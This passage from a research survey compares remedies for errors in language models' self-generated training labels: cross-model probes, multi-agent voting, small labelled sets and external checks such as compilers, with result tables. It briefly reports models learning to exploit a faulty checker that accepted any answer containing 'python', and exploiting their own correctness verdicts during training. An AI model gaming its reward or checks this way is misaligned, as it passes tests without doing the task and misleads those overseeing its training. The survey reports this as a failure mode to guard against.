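Models from a different family helped more than models of similar size from the same family, but size mattered more than family. A 70-billion-parameter model may help because it answers more questions correctly. The small gain from Llama-3.2-3B is better evidence that different errors are useful in themselves, since that model is less than half the size of the one it checks. All these probes learned from true labels, so the method uses outside information from both the second model and the labels.

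A second model can help only with errors it does not share. Other models repeated fewer than a third of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, but the overlap is more serious among language-model judges. The ten judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

Letting models confer can make a shared mistake look more certain. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu had models answer multiple-choice questions, see how other models had voted, and answer again. A revision does harm exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter that keeps corrections and rejects harmful revisions has to judge whether the first answer was right, as a self-label does. The best available signals of this had AUROCs of about 0.64–0.89 across six model families, but in Hu's simulation a filter needed about 0.96 to stop groups from settling on a wrong answer.

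Whether a group of agents reached the right consensus depended mostly on whether most of them were right at first. On TruthfulQA, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus 71–100% of the time, compared with at most 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference. Groups that mixed different models scored 60–66%, below the 71–77% of their best member.

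Hu gave the models only votes and, in some runs, confidence, so the experiments don't show what would happen if models could exchange arguments or evidence. The results do suggest letting models see some disagreement, because they abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when the other votes were unanimously wrong as when the votes were mixed.

### Adding a few true labels

True labels for a few hundred answers can train a filter for many thousands more. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, had a half-billion-parameter model answer 200 mathematics questions and marked its solutions against an answer key. They trained a copy of the model to predict these marks, then used the copy to judge the model's solutions to 100,000 unlabelled questions. For training, they kept only the 2,911 solutions that the copy rated most likely to be correct.

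| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled questions | 26.6% |
| 200 labelled questions and all 100,000 self-written solutions | 25.6% |
| 200 labelled questions and the 2,911 selected solutions | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled questions | 30.6% |

The selected solutions were almost as useful as another 2,800 true labels. Kato and colleagues also used 500 labelled questions to decide when to stop training. Including these, the comparison is between 700 labels and 3,500, which is a smaller proportional saving than 200 against 3,000. The test set had only 500 questions, so the gain of 3.5 points over the 200 labels alone is about 18 questions. On a second task, answering questions about images, the gain was 2.3 points.

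In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a probe as the filter. The model's task was to fill in the parameters of a tool call, the command an AI agent sends to another program. For most benchmarks they had 150–500 labelled calls and 250–2,000 unlabelled requests. They trained a model on the labelled calls, then trained a probe to read the model's activations just before it wrote each value and predict whether that value would be right. The model wrote seven candidate calls for each unlabelled request. They added the highest-scoring call to the training data if its average probe score passed a threshold, usually 0.9.

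The table shows how often the trained models got every parameter right, averaged over five models and seven benchmarks.

| Training data | Calls entirely right |
|---|---|
| None | 19.7% |
| Labelled calls only | 51.6% |
| Labelled calls and self-written calls, unfiltered | 53.9% |
| The same, filtered by mean log-probability | 44.2% |
| The same, filtered by majority vote | 48.9% |
| The same, filtered by the probe | 59.6% |

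Adding self-written calls filtered by confidence or agreement gave worse results than adding none, while adding those selected by the probe beat using the labelled calls alone in all 35 combinations of model and benchmark. Wrong labels may not fully explain the other filters' poor results. With the confidence filter, one model's score on one benchmark fell from 77.0% to 7.1%, which suggests that the filter also tended to select calls with some unhelpful form. Most results come from a single training run, so individual figures are uncertain.

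The probe needed labels from its own task. Its AUROC was 0.986 on the kind of call it was trained on, but only 0.71–0.77 on another benchmark. A small labelled set, like a small audit sample, can also miss a rare blind spot.

When nobody can label the hard task, true labels from an easier one may help. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.87, higher than that of any method trained on a set of almost entirely safe commands. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it was only 0.67.

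Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on the CCS loss together with easy labels, such as which of two numbers is larger, hoping that the labels would steer CCS away from irrelevant features. This helped only sometimes. On the political statements in LIAR, both the easy-label probe and the combined probe still followed political leaning more closely than factual accuracy.

### Checks that do not rely on a model's judgement

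For some tasks, a program can check an answer without using a language model. A compiler and a set of tests can check software, and a proof checker such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. Numerical tests work where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a function is an integral of $xe^x$ if its slope equals $xe^x$ everywhere. At $x = 1$ the slope should be about 2.718. The correct answer, $(x-1)e^x$, has that slope, but the wrong answer $xe^x$ has a slope of about 5.437. A wrong answer is very unlikely to pass this test at several points.

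He and colleagues argue that such checks can support much longer training than self-labels, because a compiler stays equally reliable as the model changes. But a check covers only what it was written to test. If a model misreads the request and then writes its own software tests, the program can pass them all and still do the wrong thing. Similarly, a formal proof can be valid but prove a different theorem from the intended one. A model can also learn to exploit a flaw in the check during training, as happened in a study by Egashira and colleagues, where a faulty checker accepted anything containing the word "python".

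He and colleagues tested a related idea on Countdown puzzles, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 20, one solution is (7 − 3) × 5. A solution takes some searching to find but can be checked with one calculation. They trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles, using each model's own correctness labels for its solutions as the reward.

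Both models reached higher accuracy than when trained with mean log-probability as the reward. Reward accuracy fell until around step 200, as the models learned to exploit their own verdicts. It then recovered and settled above 50%, and the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Without instruction tuning, the model succeeded with only one of two prompts requesting the verdict.

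The reward in the self-verification runs came from the model itself, although He and colleagues present this as a case study of external rewards. A program that calculates each expression would be a true outside check, but they used one only to measure the results and to reward a separate comparison run. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that self-judgement can work well when checking is much easier than solving. It gives little reason to expect self-judgement to work well on questions where a model needs the same knowledge to check an answer as to produce it.

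Many tasks have no complete check. No program can decide whether an essay is insightful, whether a policy is fair, or whether an informal argument about a new research question is sound. Checking factual answers requires a reliable source, and checking medical or legal answers often requires an expert. Even tasks with a strict format may be only partly checkable. Yu, Sun and colleagues examined failed tool calls by seven leading models and found that only 2.1% broke the rules for how a call must be written, so a format check would have accepted the rest.

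### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Cost | Error it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | Rewordings, and samples for both versions | Sampling error, and systematic errors that depend on wording | Gains of 1–4 points over a plain vote on three mathematics benchmarks, none on AIME 2024 |
| Soft votes and penalties (RESTRAIN) | Extra settings to tune | Mainly sampling error; preserves right answers that lose the vote | 51.0% on average, against 42.2% for a plain vote |
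| Tool-verified vote | A program written and run for every sample | Systematic errors in calculation, but not shared misreadings | About 2 points on the harder MATH-500 levels and 5 on AIME 2024 for one model; a loss with a very weak verifier |
| Cross-model probe | A second model and labelled answers | Systematic errors the second model does not share | AUROC on self-consistent errors up from 0.81 to 0.86 |
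| More agents that see each other's votes | More models or copies, and further rounds of answers | Scattered errors, if most agents start out right | No improvement from 6 to 24 agents |
| A few true labels from the same task | Between 150 and 700 labels in most tests | Systematic errors that appear among the labels | Gains of 3.5 and 8 points over training on the labels alone |
| True labels from an easier task | Cheap labels | Systematic errors, if the two tasks are similar enough for the model | AUROC of 0.87 with a large model and 0.67 with a small one; failed on political statements |
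| Compiler, proof checker, solver or numerical test | A precise statement of the task; usually cheap to run | Systematic errors, except mistakes in the statement or gaps in the test | 78.5% on logic puzzles with a solver, against 48.6% for a plain vote |
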